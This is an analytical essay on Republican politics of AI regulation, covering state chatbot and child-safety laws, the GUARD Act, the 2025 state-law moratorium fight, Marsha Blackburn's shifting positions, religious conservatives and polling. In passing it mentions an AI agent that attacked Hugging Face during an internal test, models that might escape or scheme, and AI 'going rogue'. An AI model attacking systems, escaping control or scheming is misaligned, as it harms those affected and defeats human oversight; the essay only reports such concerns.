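Republican legislatures have mostly passed laws on particular uses of AI. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects people's voices from unauthorized AI imitation, and nobody in either chamber voted against it. A 2025 Utah law requires companies that offer mental health chatbots to tell users they are talking to AI, and restricts what the companies can do with users' data. Florida's "Brooke's Law", from the same year, requires online platforms to remove fake nude images within 48 hours of a victim's request.

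Texas went further with its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026 after passing with large majorities from both parties. It bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, discriminate unlawfully, or produce child sexual abuse material. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and companies have 60 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty.

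None of these laws addresses catastrophic AI risk. The Texas law comes closest because it covers systems built to incite violence, but it requires intent, so it would not apply to a developer that lost control of a system by accident. In 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a more relevant bill that would have required the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and protecting children. The White House opposed the bill, and it died.

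In December 2025, Florida Governor Ron DeSantis proposed what he called an AI bill of rights. It would have given parents more control over their children's use of chatbots, required companies to tell people when they were talking to AI, and stopped AI from posing as a licensed therapist. Florida's Senate passed a bill based on the proposal, but the House, which Republicans also control, did not vote on it before the regular session ended in March 2026. A governor's support, even for modest protections like these, is therefore a poor measure of what Republican legislators will do. DeSantis has also criticized the Trump administration for trying to override state AI laws.

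### The GUARD Act in Congress

The federal GUARD Act would apply rules like these nationally. Hawley introduced it in October 2025 with Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, and the Democrats Mark Warner, Richard Blumenthal and Chris Murphy, according to Senator Warner's office's *Warner Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (2026). It would:

- ban AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a friend or partner, for anyone under 18
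- require chatbots to verify users' ages
- make chatbots disclose that they are not human and have no professional credentials
- create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 in April 2026. Hawley told Fox News, in *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, that the industry had lobbied hard against it at the last minute. Civil liberties groups and privacy advocates objected that its language was too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Britt urged leaders of both parties to bring the bill quickly to the Senate floor.

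All 22 committee members voted yes, including Ted Cruz, who led the attempt to pass a moratorium on state AI laws. A senator can therefore vote to restrict chatbots for children while opposing most other AI regulation.

### Child protection as a test of the prediction

Republicans supported child-safety rules for technology long before they had views on AI. Republican-led states were among the first to require age checks for pornography sites and parental consent for social media accounts. A 2024 prediction that Republicans would oppose safety rules for advanced AI could still be right even if they supported rules to protect children.

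Suppose that Republicans who support safety rules for advanced AI have a 95 percent chance of voting for a bill like the GUARD Act, and those who oppose such rules have a 90 percent chance. If the two groups were the same size, knowing that a member voted for the bill would raise the chance that the member supports the rules from 50 percent to only about 51 percent. These numbers are invented, but Cruz's vote suggests that the real chances are also close.

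The Texas state senator Angela Paxton told Woolf that she wanted Texas to remain "a light touch regulation state" that did not obstruct innovation, but that she also wanted guardrails to protect children. Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that favours caution, told Woolf that AI skeptics have two groups of concerns, immediate harms and existential or long-term risks. Paxton's guardrails deal with immediate harms, and a legislator could support them all without accepting any of the concerns about existential or long-term risks.

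Republican efforts to protect children from AI contradict the broader prediction that Republicans would become accelerationists. An accelerationist would be unlikely to support criminal penalties for chatbot companies or ask a court to order a redesign of ChatGPT. People who made the prediction in 2024 often did not separate it from the narrower one, and the broader prediction now looks wrong about many Republicans.

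Supporters of wider AI rules could reply that child protection work makes those rules easier to achieve. An office that investigates chatbots gains the means to obtain internal safety records and lawyers who understand AI companies. It can also use the same law against a company that lies about its tests for dangerous capabilities. The October suits support this argument, because the states began with ChatGPT's effects on users and added a demand about self-improving models. Fiefia's Utah bill likewise covered both child protection and catastrophic risk.

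However, consumer protection law deals with products and the people who use them. The agent that attacked Hugging Face was running in an internal test, not serving a customer, and OpenAI had not yet released one of the two models behind it. A company that admitted its next model might be catastrophic would be hard to accuse of deception, though a state could still call its conduct unfair. Courts also usually act after someone has been hurt. Age checks and bans on companion chatbots, which make up most of the GUARD Act, would not stop a dangerous model from escaping.

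The power to investigate seems much more useful against wider risks than the chatbot rules themselves. The outcome of the October suits will give a better idea of whether Republican attorneys general want to use that power against those risks. If they settle for parental controls and a large payment, they probably made the demand about self-improving models only as leverage. Rejecting such an offer to keep the demand would mean giving up the payment and the parental controls to limit advanced AI.

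## State authority: Marsha Blackburn and the fight over preemption

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. It would have stopped Republican states from enforcing many of their laws protecting children and performers. The ban was a form of preemption, in which a federal act overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress often sets a federal standard when it preempts state laws, but this ban set none. Republicans have argued about preemption ever since, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee is the hardest of them to classify because she has changed her position so often.

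### A ten-year ban inside the budget bill

The ban was one clause of the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's tax and spending package. The House Commerce Committee introduced it on 12 May. Under the wording quoted in *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, no state could "enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The House passed the package that month. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted for it, then said she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted no. A vote for a package this large is weak evidence of what its supporters thought of one clause.

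Senate Republicans planned to pass the package under a procedure that needs only 50 votes instead of the usual 60 but requires every provision to affect the budget. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition for receiving federal money, first from broadband grants and later from a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure (Washington Times, 2025). A state that wanted a share of the fund would have to stop regulating AI for ten years. The Senate parliamentarian ruled on 22 June that Cruz's version met the budget test, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, still warned that a loophole put all $42 billion of the states' broadband money at risk.

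Supporters of the moratorium argued that fifty sets of state rules would slow American companies and help China catch up. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* includes endorsements from business groups including the National Association of Manufacturers and the National Retail Federation.

The Texas Tribune (2025) named four Republican senators as the most ardent opponents of preemption: Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. Blackburn wrote to Senate Majority Leader John Thune to object, and Hawley signed her letter. John Cornyn of Texas was "concerned" about his state's new AI law but doubted that federal regulation could keep up with the technology. The Alliance for Secure AI appealed to fear of AI itself. It planned advertisements on Fox News streaming and Newsmax to remind conservatives that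 Republicans, including Cruz, had once warned about AI "going rogue".

### Objections from Republican states

State officials had the most to lose, and attorneys general of both parties called on Congress to remove the clause. On 18 June, Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, joined Blackburn, Cantwell and Washington's Democratic attorney general at a press briefing. Skrmetti said the moratorium would leave the country "at the mercy of the judgment of Big Tech" for a decade, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025). In a separate letter, 260 state legislators asked the Senate to drop the clause. They included 130 Republicans and 129 Democrats, a nearly even split that the organizers probably intended.

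Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, and 16 other Republican governors (2025) wrote to congressional leaders on 27 June. They praised the rest of the package and endorsed Trump's "vision of American AI dominance". But they objected that the moratorium would block ordinary protections, such as Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's requirement to tell people when they are dealing with AI. They accepted that AI was a contest with China but wrote that America should not sacrifice its people's health and safety to win it. They also complained that Congress was taking a power away from the states without a proper public debate.

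The 17 signers were a majority of the 27 Republican governors then in office. Greg Abbott of Texas and Ron DeSantis of Florida did not sign, although DeSantis later became one of preemption's loudest critics. The letter mentions jobs and changes to "ways of life", but not AI escaping human control.

Texas had a practical reason to worry about a federal ban, because its legislature meets every two years, had just gone home, and could not have responded until 2027. State senator Angela Paxton told Woolf that this was her first thought on hearing of the moratorium. On 30 June she wrote to Cruz and Cornyn, asking them to remove it. In the passage Texas Scorecard quoted, she appealed to "the spirit of federalism", to protecting Texans from harm, and to the state's need for flexibility in what she called the "imminent" AI revolution. As The Dallas Express pointed out, family politics may also have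 played a part, because her husband, Ken Paxton, was trying to take Cornyn's Senate seat.

### The five-year compromise and its collapse

On Sunday 29 June Blackburn gave up her plan to strike the clause and agreed with Cruz on a new version. It would last five years, with exceptions for state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, image and likeness. In a statement quoted by Axios (2025), she said she was "pleased" that Cruz had agreed to exempt laws protecting children, creators and other vulnerable people.

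The exceptions were narrower than that suggests. Under the text printed in the Congressional Record, a state that accepted money from the new fund could keep enforcing a general law on one of these subjects only if the law dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden." A ban on sexual conversations between chatbots and minors, for example, burdens chatbots far more than other products, so a company could have argued in court that the exception didn't cover it. A coalition of more than 130 organizations made this objection, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, warned that even Tennessee's law against imitating performers' voices might be unenforceable.

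The text also gave some support to Cantwell's warning about broadband. If a state took any of the new money and then broke the condition, the government could take back "grant funds awarded" to it, and the wording did not limit this to the new money. A state could avoid the risk by taking none of the $500 million.

Steve Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage, and she abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it. She said the clause could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Axios, 2025). She added that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" such as the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy law, so she was willing to override the states on those terms.

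Her decision may have decided the outcome. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to strike the moratorium, they needed four Republicans, and exactly four had objected loudly. Without Blackburn they would have had 50 votes, and a tied amendment fails. Cruz told the Senate that the compromise would have passed easily. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which lobbied against the moratorium, told Woolf that by one in the morning everyone realized there were not enough votes. Both accounts could be right, since Cruz was describing the situation before Blackburn withdrew.

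### What the 99–1 vote measures

Early on 1 July Cruz withdrew the compromise. He said Trump had called it a "terrific agreement", and he blamed its failure on outside interests, including China, Democratic politicians and left-wing groups. He then said many colleagues would rather not vote on the matter, and suggested a voice vote, which leaves no record of individual votes, on Blackburn's amendment to strike the whole clause. Blackburn asked for a roll call. The amendment passed 99–1. Cruz voted for it, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against.

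*As the US Midterms Approach*, a March 2026 commentary on Schneier on Security, cites the Senate vote as proof that Congress was "essentially unanimous" against a moratorium, but the order of events does not support that reading. The moratorium had already failed by the time senators voted, so a supporter gained nothing by defending it and risked a campaign ad about siding with Big Tech against children. Cruz had promoted the clause for weeks and had wanted the five-year version to pass hours earlier, yet he is recorded among its opponents.

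The days before the deal give a better estimate of firm opposition, because objecting then meant defying a committee chairman and slowing the president's main bill. Four of the 53 Republican senators had openly led the opposition by then, compared with 52 who voted to strike. Others probably agreed in private. Two of the four had other complaints about the package. The Washington Times reported that Paul had announced he would vote against the whole bill, and it counted Johnson among the undecided fiscal hawks. Only Blackburn's and Hawley's objections clearly concerned AI.

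The vote shows that few Republican senators cared enough about the moratorium to support it once it was losing. It also meant that any senator who later voted for a similar ban would have to explain the change.

### Trump's order and the Republican replies

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn, hoping to put a moratorium in the annual defence bill, which Congress rarely fails to pass. Paxton sent a second letter to Cruz and Cornyn in November, this time with eight other Republican state senators and seven Democrats. On 26 November Rep. Matsui's office (2025) released a letter to the leaders of both parties opposing both the plan and a proposed executive order on the same subject. Congress did not enact a moratorium.

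Trump signed his order on 11 December. Mitchell reports that it directed the attorney general to set up an AI litigation task force to challenge state AI laws. It also directed David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to recommend a federal law that would preempt state laws that conflicted with the administration's policy. Under the order, the administration would also withhold some federal funds from states that regulated AI.

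The Schneier commentary's claim that the order "neutered" state regulation goes too far, because a president cannot repeal a state law by order. The task force has to persuade a judge that a particular law conflicts with the Constitution or with federal law, and Congress has passed very little AI law that a state law could conflict with. The threat of a lawsuit or a lost grant could still discourage a legislature from acting, especially in a small state.

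DeSantis and Hawley criticized the order. Texas lawmakers of both parties also opposed it (Route Fifty, *Texas lawmakers from both parties oppose Trump's order targeting state AI laws*, 2025). Paxton said she wanted Texas to lead in AI but not in "AI generated child porn". In June 2026 DeSantis called the administration's preemption attempt "bad policy" and "even worse politics", according to the Institute for Family Studies.

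These replies are better evidence of sincere opposition than the 99–1 vote, because the president had by then made his position clear and the critics chose to speak against it. Still, governors and state legislators answer to their own voters, and many Republican voters also dislike Big Tech. DeSantis, for example, had his own AI proposals at stake, so staying silent might have been more awkward for him than objecting.

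### The federal bills of 2026

The argument then moved from whether to stop state regulation to what Congress would offer in exchange. Blackburn outlined a federal framework in December 2025 and published the text on 18 March 2026 as the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. She told Mitchell that Trump had asked her to introduce it. On 20 March the White House released a competing framework, which Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) summarizes as broad preemption with "light-touch" regulation by existing agencies.

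In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June. According to the research group LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wrote that she agreed partly because of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them, and on 23 July the six introduced the part on advanced models separately as the Frontier Act.

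| Proposal | Backers | Effect on state laws | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Blackburn | Overrides at least some AI laws, keeps some state consumer protection powers | Discussion draft, not formally introduced when released in March 2026 |
| White House framework | Trump administration | Broad preemption | Recommendation to Congress |
| Great American AI Act | Three Republicans, three Democrats | Bars laws on the development of AI models for three years | Discussion draft; the Frontier Act, drawn from it, went to two committees |

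Blackburn's draft is nearly 300 pages long and combines proposals from senators of both parties. Roll Call (2026) noted in March that most of the bills in it had not yet had a committee vote. In April she told Mitchell (2026) that she expected her bill to be the one that moved forward in committee. She wanted it to prevail over an approach that overrode state rules in return for only minimal safeguards. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes her draft as part of a Republican push for preemption and reports that House Democrats introduced a bill to protect state AI laws the same day.

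The House draft is more precise about what states would lose. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, Section 121 would preempt state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still enforce general laws and regulate how companies release, sell and use AI. A state could therefore restrict companion chatbots for children, but it could not make a developer test a model for dangerous abilities during training. Republicans who opposed the 2025 moratorium because of child safety would have much less reason to object to this one. People worried about catastrophic AI risk would lose state rules on the subject that concerned them most, but would gain federal transparency rules.

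Neither party united behind the House draft. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, supported preemption but wanted a bill from the Energy and Commerce Committee instead. A commission of House Democrats rejected the draft on the day it appeared, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" (Roll Call, *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*, 2026). The union federation AFL-CIO also rejected it that day, as did Americans for Responsible Innovation, which objected to the three-year override.

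LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the separate bill after its referral to committee. Eleven other AI bills or measures cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

### Blackburn's changes of position

Within a year Blackburn opposed a state-law moratorium, accepted a shorter one, led the vote to kill it and then wrote a bill that would override state laws. A critic could reasonably conclude that she yields to pressure. She had negotiated the five-year text herself, so she either missed the "undue burden" clause or thought it acceptable until Bannon and the child-safety groups complained. When Trump later asked for a federal standard, she wrote a bill to create one and named it after him.

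Blackburn's stated reasons have changed less than her votes. On the Senate floor in July 2025, she listed bills on privacy and on digital copies of performers that Congress had failed to pass, and said the states had acted in its place. The two performers' bills she named, the NO FAKES Act and the COPIED Act, address the same problem as Tennessee's law on voices. Since at least that week, she has held that states should keep their laws until strong federal ones replace them. In an article for The Daily Signal's *Why America Needs One Rulebook for AI*, she contrasted a "blanket AI moratorium" with her own bill, which would preempt state protections "with strong federal guardrails". Mike Davis, a conservative legal activist who had fought the 2025 moratorium, endorsed the bill, including its preemption.

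The five-year deal fits this account least well, because it would have suspended state laws with no federal replacement. Blackburn seems to have believed that its exceptions would protect the laws she cared about. That reading is charitable, but it is consistent with her withdrawal from the deal after critics argued that Tennessee's own law might be suspended.

Blackburn was running for governor of Tennessee in 2026, which gave her political reasons to defend state power and protect the state's musicians, but also to stay close to Trump. Supporting a federal standard with strict rules let her do both. Yet neither the music industry nor Trump required her to include a mandatory testing program for advanced AI in her draft, or to cosponsor Hawley's testing bill. Those choices are the best evidence that her concern extends to loss of control over AI, even though she talks far more about "children,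 creators, conservatives, and communities".

### Concern about AI or belief in federalism

Federalism, the division of power between the states and the national government, has long been a conservative cause, so a Republican could oppose the moratorium without worrying about AI. Politicians who want to protect state authority and those who worry about AI should differ when Congress offers a strong federal law in return for preempting state laws. The table gives the position each kind of politician would most likely take if they had no other motive.

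| Proposal | Believes in state authority on principle | Worries about AI | Wants light regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium with no federal rules | Oppose | Oppose | Support |
| Preemption with weak federal rules | Oppose | Oppose | Support |
| Preemption with strong federal rules | Oppose | Probably support | Oppose |

Federalists and people worried about AI both opposed the 2025 moratorium, which came with no federal rules, so that fight doesn't show which concern mattered more to a given opponent. Blackburn's later bill suggests that she cares more about AI's effects than about state authority. Hawley's proposal for a federal testing program suggests the same about him, since a senator who wanted Washington to leave AI to the states would be unlikely to propose one. Roy's flat rejection of preemption looks more like a defence of state authority, although a single remark is weak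 evidence.

The governors are harder to classify. They used the standard federalist phrase "laboratories of democracy" for the states and objected to losing "the right of any state to regulate" AI. But they also said Congress "should get behind" protections like those in Arkansas and Utah, which suggests that at least some of them would accept federal rules. They also had a simpler motive, since most politicians dislike seeing someone else cancel their laws, whatever the laws are about. Paxton's letters show the same mix of motives. Cornyn, who wanted to protect the Texas law but doubted Congress could write a good one, comes closer to the federalist position.

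A politician's support for strong preemption would not show which AI dangers they have in mind. Nearly everything the Republican opponents of preemption defended in 2025 concerned children, explicit images, performers or consumers. But because they succeeded, states could still pass laws on catastrophic risk, such as the Utah bill that the White House and a Republican legislator clashed over in 2026.

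## Human dignity: religious conservatives

Some religious conservatives object to advanced AI on religious grounds that have little to do with who owns it or which government regulates it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that evangelicals believe God created humans in his image and gave them a special place on Earth, and that nothing else should supersede them. Steinhauser called this "the crux of what is going on on the right". If he is correct, part of the Republican base has a reason to oppose superintelligence that would hold even if conservatives ran every AI company.

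### From the image of God to limits on AI

The argument starts from two premises: God made humans in his own image, as Genesis says, and this status does not depend on intelligence. The Southern Baptist Convention, the country's largest Protestant denomination, took that position in June 2023. Its resolution *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* traces human worth to a status God grants rather than to "human capacities". *Image and Artifact*, a Protestant statement in 24 articles, applies the same idea to machines. It denies that God's image consists "merely in intelligence, computation, or the use of language", so a system that outperformed every human would still be only an artifact.

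In September 2025, Melania Trump told technology executives to treat AI "as we would our own children". Brad Littlejohn objected in WORLD that children's interests must come far above those of AI.

But the two premises do not show that building a superior mind is wrong, because a cleverer machine cannot take away human worth if that worth never depended on being the cleverest creature. Steinhauser's conclusion needs a further premise, and religious writers have offered several.

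Many religious conservatives warn of idolatry. A Vatican document from January 2025, which Perrigo quotes in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, warned that AI may be more seductive than older idols because it can speak, or seem to. *Image and Artifact* holds that a machine cannot become a god but that people may treat it as one. Joe Allen of *War Room* told Woolf that trying to create something greater than the human mind, "a de facto God", was among the most blasphemous things anyone could do. Because he objects to the attempt itself, his objection would apply even to a superintelligence that nobody worshipped and that stayed under perfect control.

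A more worldly premise is that superintelligence might kill people, who bear God's image. This gives believers a reason to care about a catastrophe, but they still need technical evidence to judge whether one is likely. Some doctrine may even reassure them. The Southern Baptists also affirmed in 2023 that God will end the world "in His own time and in His own way", and that no technology can usurp his power. A believer could conclude that AI will not end humanity, although that doctrine doesn't rule out a disaster that kills millions.

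The case against AI companions requires fewer assumptions. *Image and Artifact* describes love and friendship as goods that belong to persons, and warns against giving up real neighbours for a machine that "cannot love in return". If that is true, a companion chatbot can harm a lonely child by taking the place of people, even if it is always polite and not very capable. The products already exist, so a legislator can support restricting them without believing any forecast about superintelligence. This reasoning supports the GUARD Act's ban on AI companions for minors, but it gives no reason to test a frontier model for scheming.

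Religious arguments about responsibility apply to both kinds of AI. *Image and Artifact* denies that a system's autonomy or opacity excuses the people who made it. This position is close to Josh Hawley's case for holding developers liable when their agents attack someone, but the paper leaves the legislation to others.

### What the Southern Baptists resolved

A former head of the denomination's public policy arm writes in The Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023) that delegates overwhelmingly approved the 2023 resolution. Such resolutions bind no one, the article explains, but are a serious sign of where Southern Baptists agree. The policy arm, the ERLC, says in *Support Efforts to Shape Artificial Intelligence and Technology that Emphasize Human Dignity* that no denomination had made such a statement before.

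The delegates asked civic, industry and government leaders to "develop, maintain, regulate, and use" AI with the utmost care. They did this four months before Biden's executive order, so they were not reacting to Trump's second term. But they did not call for a specific law, and they opposed both "fearful rejection" and "uncritical embrace" of the technology. They expected AI to surpass human ability in particular ways and did not ask anyone to prevent it.

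Three years later, AI was much more prominent in politics but absent from the denomination's agenda. Southern Baptists adopted 11 nonbinding resolutions in June 2026, according to Religion News Service's *Southern Baptists oppose amnesty, political violence, women pastors at annual meeting* (2026). None of the 11 drafts in the Southern Baptist Convention's *2026 Proposed Resolutions* (2026) was about AI. In the closest one, the drafters welcomed digital tools as aids to ministry but said they could not replace a physically gathered church or its pastors. They did call on federal, state and local governments to resist legalizing assisted suicide. The Baptists may have thought their 2023 statement was enough, but a denomination that wanted Congress to restrain AI companies would probably have said so that summer.

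### The ministers' letter to Trump

On 21 May 2025 two evangelical ministers, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, sent Trump an open letter about AI. Fox News' *Trump signs 'Take It Down' bill* reports that 18 pastors and faith leaders signed it. The signatories listed on the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025) include Doug Clay, who heads the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination. Moore had served on Trump's evangelical board during his first campaign, and Rodriguez had spoken at Trump's 2017 inauguration, so Republicans could not easily dismiss the letter as left-wing. However, Perrigo notes that the Future of Life Institute's representatives circulated the letter to journalists, so it is also evidence that AI safety advocates were seeking religious allies.

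The ministers wanted powerful AI tools that cure diseases, but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". This comes close to rejecting superintelligence, but someone who objected only to uncontrollable machines could accept a superior mind that its makers had learned to control. Allen could not accept even a controlled one, and neither could anyone who took Steinhauser's description literally.

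The ministers also told Trump that they wanted the AI revolution "accelerating responsibly", not slowing down. They wrote of the race with other countries, "There is no alternative. We must win." They added that America should not do whatever it takes to win, but did not say what it should do if winning required building the machines they feared. They mainly asked for an advisory council, or an existing agency, to bring together religious leaders, ethicists and others without a commercial motive. They did not ask for mandatory testing or any other binding rule.

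One signatory, the pastor and teacher Jeff Grenell, told Woolf that he worried about AI replacing thought. He tells the pastors he trains that they may have AI write an outline but not a manuscript. He objects to how people use AI but evidently expects them to keep using it.

### Pope Leo XIV and American conservatives

Leo XIV, the first American pope, made AI the subject of his first encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of papal teaching. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, an earlier pope's letter on labour and capital. The Vatican published it ten days later.

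Pope Leo argued that displaced workers need meaningful jobs and that legislators should protect children and hold technology companies accountable, according to Devan Patel's *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* (Washington Examiner, 2026). PBS News' *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* reports that Leo also wrote that it was "not permissible" to leave irreversible, lethal decisions to AI. These demands would restrict how people use AI and who profits from it, but Matthew Walther, editor of the Catholic magazine *The Lamp*, thought they fell short. He called AI "unambiguously evil" and wanted the Church to resist it outright rather than teach people to manage it.

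*'The Grand Humbling'*, an article by an admirer of the pope in the newsletter Letters from Leo, collects Walther's complaint and several others. Raymond Arroyo, a host on the Catholic network EWTN, complained that Leo rarely mentioned sin. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan before leaving government, objected on more philosophical grounds. He thought that machines smarter than people would bring "a kind of grand humbling for humanity", and that Leo avoided the subject by insisting that AI cannot really think or understand. According to Whelan in *The Week in AI*, Ball also called the encyclical a "deeply anti-American screed".

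Ball's objection has some force. Whether a machine truly understands anything makes no difference to a worker it replaces or a government it outwits. But being humbled by a machine's reasoning doesn't undermine the image-of-God argument, because that argument never based human worth on superior reasoning.

Other conservative Catholics defended the pope. Wolfgang (2026), in *Pope Leo*, mocked right-leaning critics for mistaking the phrase "structures of sin" for Marxism, when it came from John Paul II, a famous opponent of communism. Larry Chapp, a theologian with conservative training, also supported the encyclical, according to Catholic Outlook's *Receiving Magnifica Humanitas*. Conservative Catholics therefore received conflicting cues from their own commentators.

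Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, called what he had read of the encyclical "very profound" but said he had read only "bits and pieces" and summaries, according to the National Catholic Reporter's *Catholic leaders weigh pope's AI encyclical*. Letters from Leo presents him as publicly aligned with the encyclical, but this overstates his alignment, because he had read little of it and supports Trump's hands-off approach to AI.

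### Religious arguments for building AI

Peter Thiel, the technology investor who financed Vance's 2022 Senate campaign, uses Christian ideas to reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Allen's. In lectures in Rome in early 2026, he reportedly suggested the antichrist would probably be a luddite who wanted to slow or stop progress. *Does JD Vance Have to Choose Between Pope Leo and Peter Thiel?* (2026) adds that Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Vatican on AI, responded with an essay subtitled "Should We Burn Peter Thiel?" In Thiel's view, a campaign to halt superintelligence would be spiritually suspect even if its technical arguments were good.

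Patel makes a more conventional case for building AI. He welcomes the pope's teaching on children, work and transhumanism, and thinks it gives America and its allies a moral vocabulary that Beijing cannot match. He wants them to build "human-centric" AI quickly so that the world does not depend on Chinese technology. Like the ministers, he treats human dignity as a reason to win the AI race. He concedes that Leo's calls for military restraint do not fit the administration's plans.

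### The Institute for Family Studies and its polls

The Institute for Family Studies, a research group that promotes marriage and family life, has done more than any church to turn these concerns into arguments aimed at Republican politicians. Michael Toscano, who directs its technology work, told the 2025 National Conservatism Conference that the administration should bring the AI industry and defenders of the family into government and have them negotiate. The institute campaigns against preemption, so its polls need careful reading.

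In its *Poll* of November 2025, conducted with the polling company YouGov, the Institute for Family Studies asked voters about Congress "adding a provision to a military spending bill" to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence". Among all voters, 57 percent opposed the provision and 19 percent favoured it. Harris voters opposed it by 70 to 14 percent. Trump voters opposed it by 43 to 25 percent, with 32 percent unsure. The institute announced "majorities across parties", but only a plurality of Trump voters opposed the provision. Some respondents may also have disliked putting an unrelated measure in a military bill.

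A larger survey followed in January 2026. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) questioned nearly 6,200 people, including a national sample and extra respondents in Michigan and five Republican states. They showed voters statements by five public figures without naming the speakers.

| Speaker | Gist of the statement | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
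| Pope Leo XIV | AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and entrenches an elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will greatly improve life by speeding up science | 38% |
| David Sacks | America must cut red tape to help its AI companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | AI may be civilization's best creation, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% |

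The pope's lead is weak evidence of his influence, because nobody knew the words were his. His statement was also the mildest, and a person could agree with it while opposing every AI law. Answers about specific harms are more useful. Sixty-nine percent of voters supported major fines or penalties if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant, and almost the same share supported them if a chatbot persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide. Sixty-three percent opposed children having AI friends, though some of them would allow exceptions.

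Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment in which they showed each respondent a hypothetical congressional candidate with a randomly chosen party and one position on AI, then asked whether that position made the respondent more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Trump voters favoured Republicans who would make AI companies liable for harming children. Republican-leaning voters were close to neutral on preemption nationally. In the 17 states where Trump did best, they turned against Republican candidates who supported it, but in Democratic states they favoured such candidates. The result in Democratic states contradicts Toscano and Stone's claim that there are "absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners".

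In May 2026 the Institute for Family Studies asked 1,000 Americans whether the White House should vet AI systems for safety. Its *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order* reports that 82 percent said yes and 4 percent said no, with majority support in both parties. This question is closer to catastrophic AI risk than the questions about children are, although voters give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster.

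### Whether religious leaders have changed Republican policy

There is little evidence that religious conservatives have influenced federal AI policy. Moore and Rodriguez wrote to Trump in the month the House passed the moratorium on state AI laws, but their letter did not mention state laws. Woolf lists religious conservatives among the moratorium's opponents but does not name any minister who changed a lawmaker's vote. Trump's order that December assigned the federal AI framework to two White House advisers, not to the kind of council the ministers had requested.

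Patel cites Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act as a sign that Congress is moving in the pope's direction. Blackburn published the bill's text two months before the encyclical appeared, so the encyclical cannot have inspired it. Republicans who already wanted to protect children may find religious arguments useful, even if those arguments were not what first persuaded them.

Religious leaders' influence could be slower and harder to see. A pastor or a pope can give Republican voters a cue that does not come from either party, and voters who trust it might resist Trump's cues on AI. Toscano and Stone could test this by attributing a statement in their survey to the pope or a well-known evangelical for half the respondents and leaving it anonymous for the rest. The difference in responses among Republicans would show whether the speaker's name persuades them.

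## Jobs, electricity bills and data centers

Josh Hawley told Axios that Republicans should stand "on the side of working people" against AI companies. His economic case is that AI may take people's jobs and that the data centers that run it may raise their electricity bills. Neither complaint depends on a view about human dignity or the power of Big Tech, which probably helped both spread in 2026.

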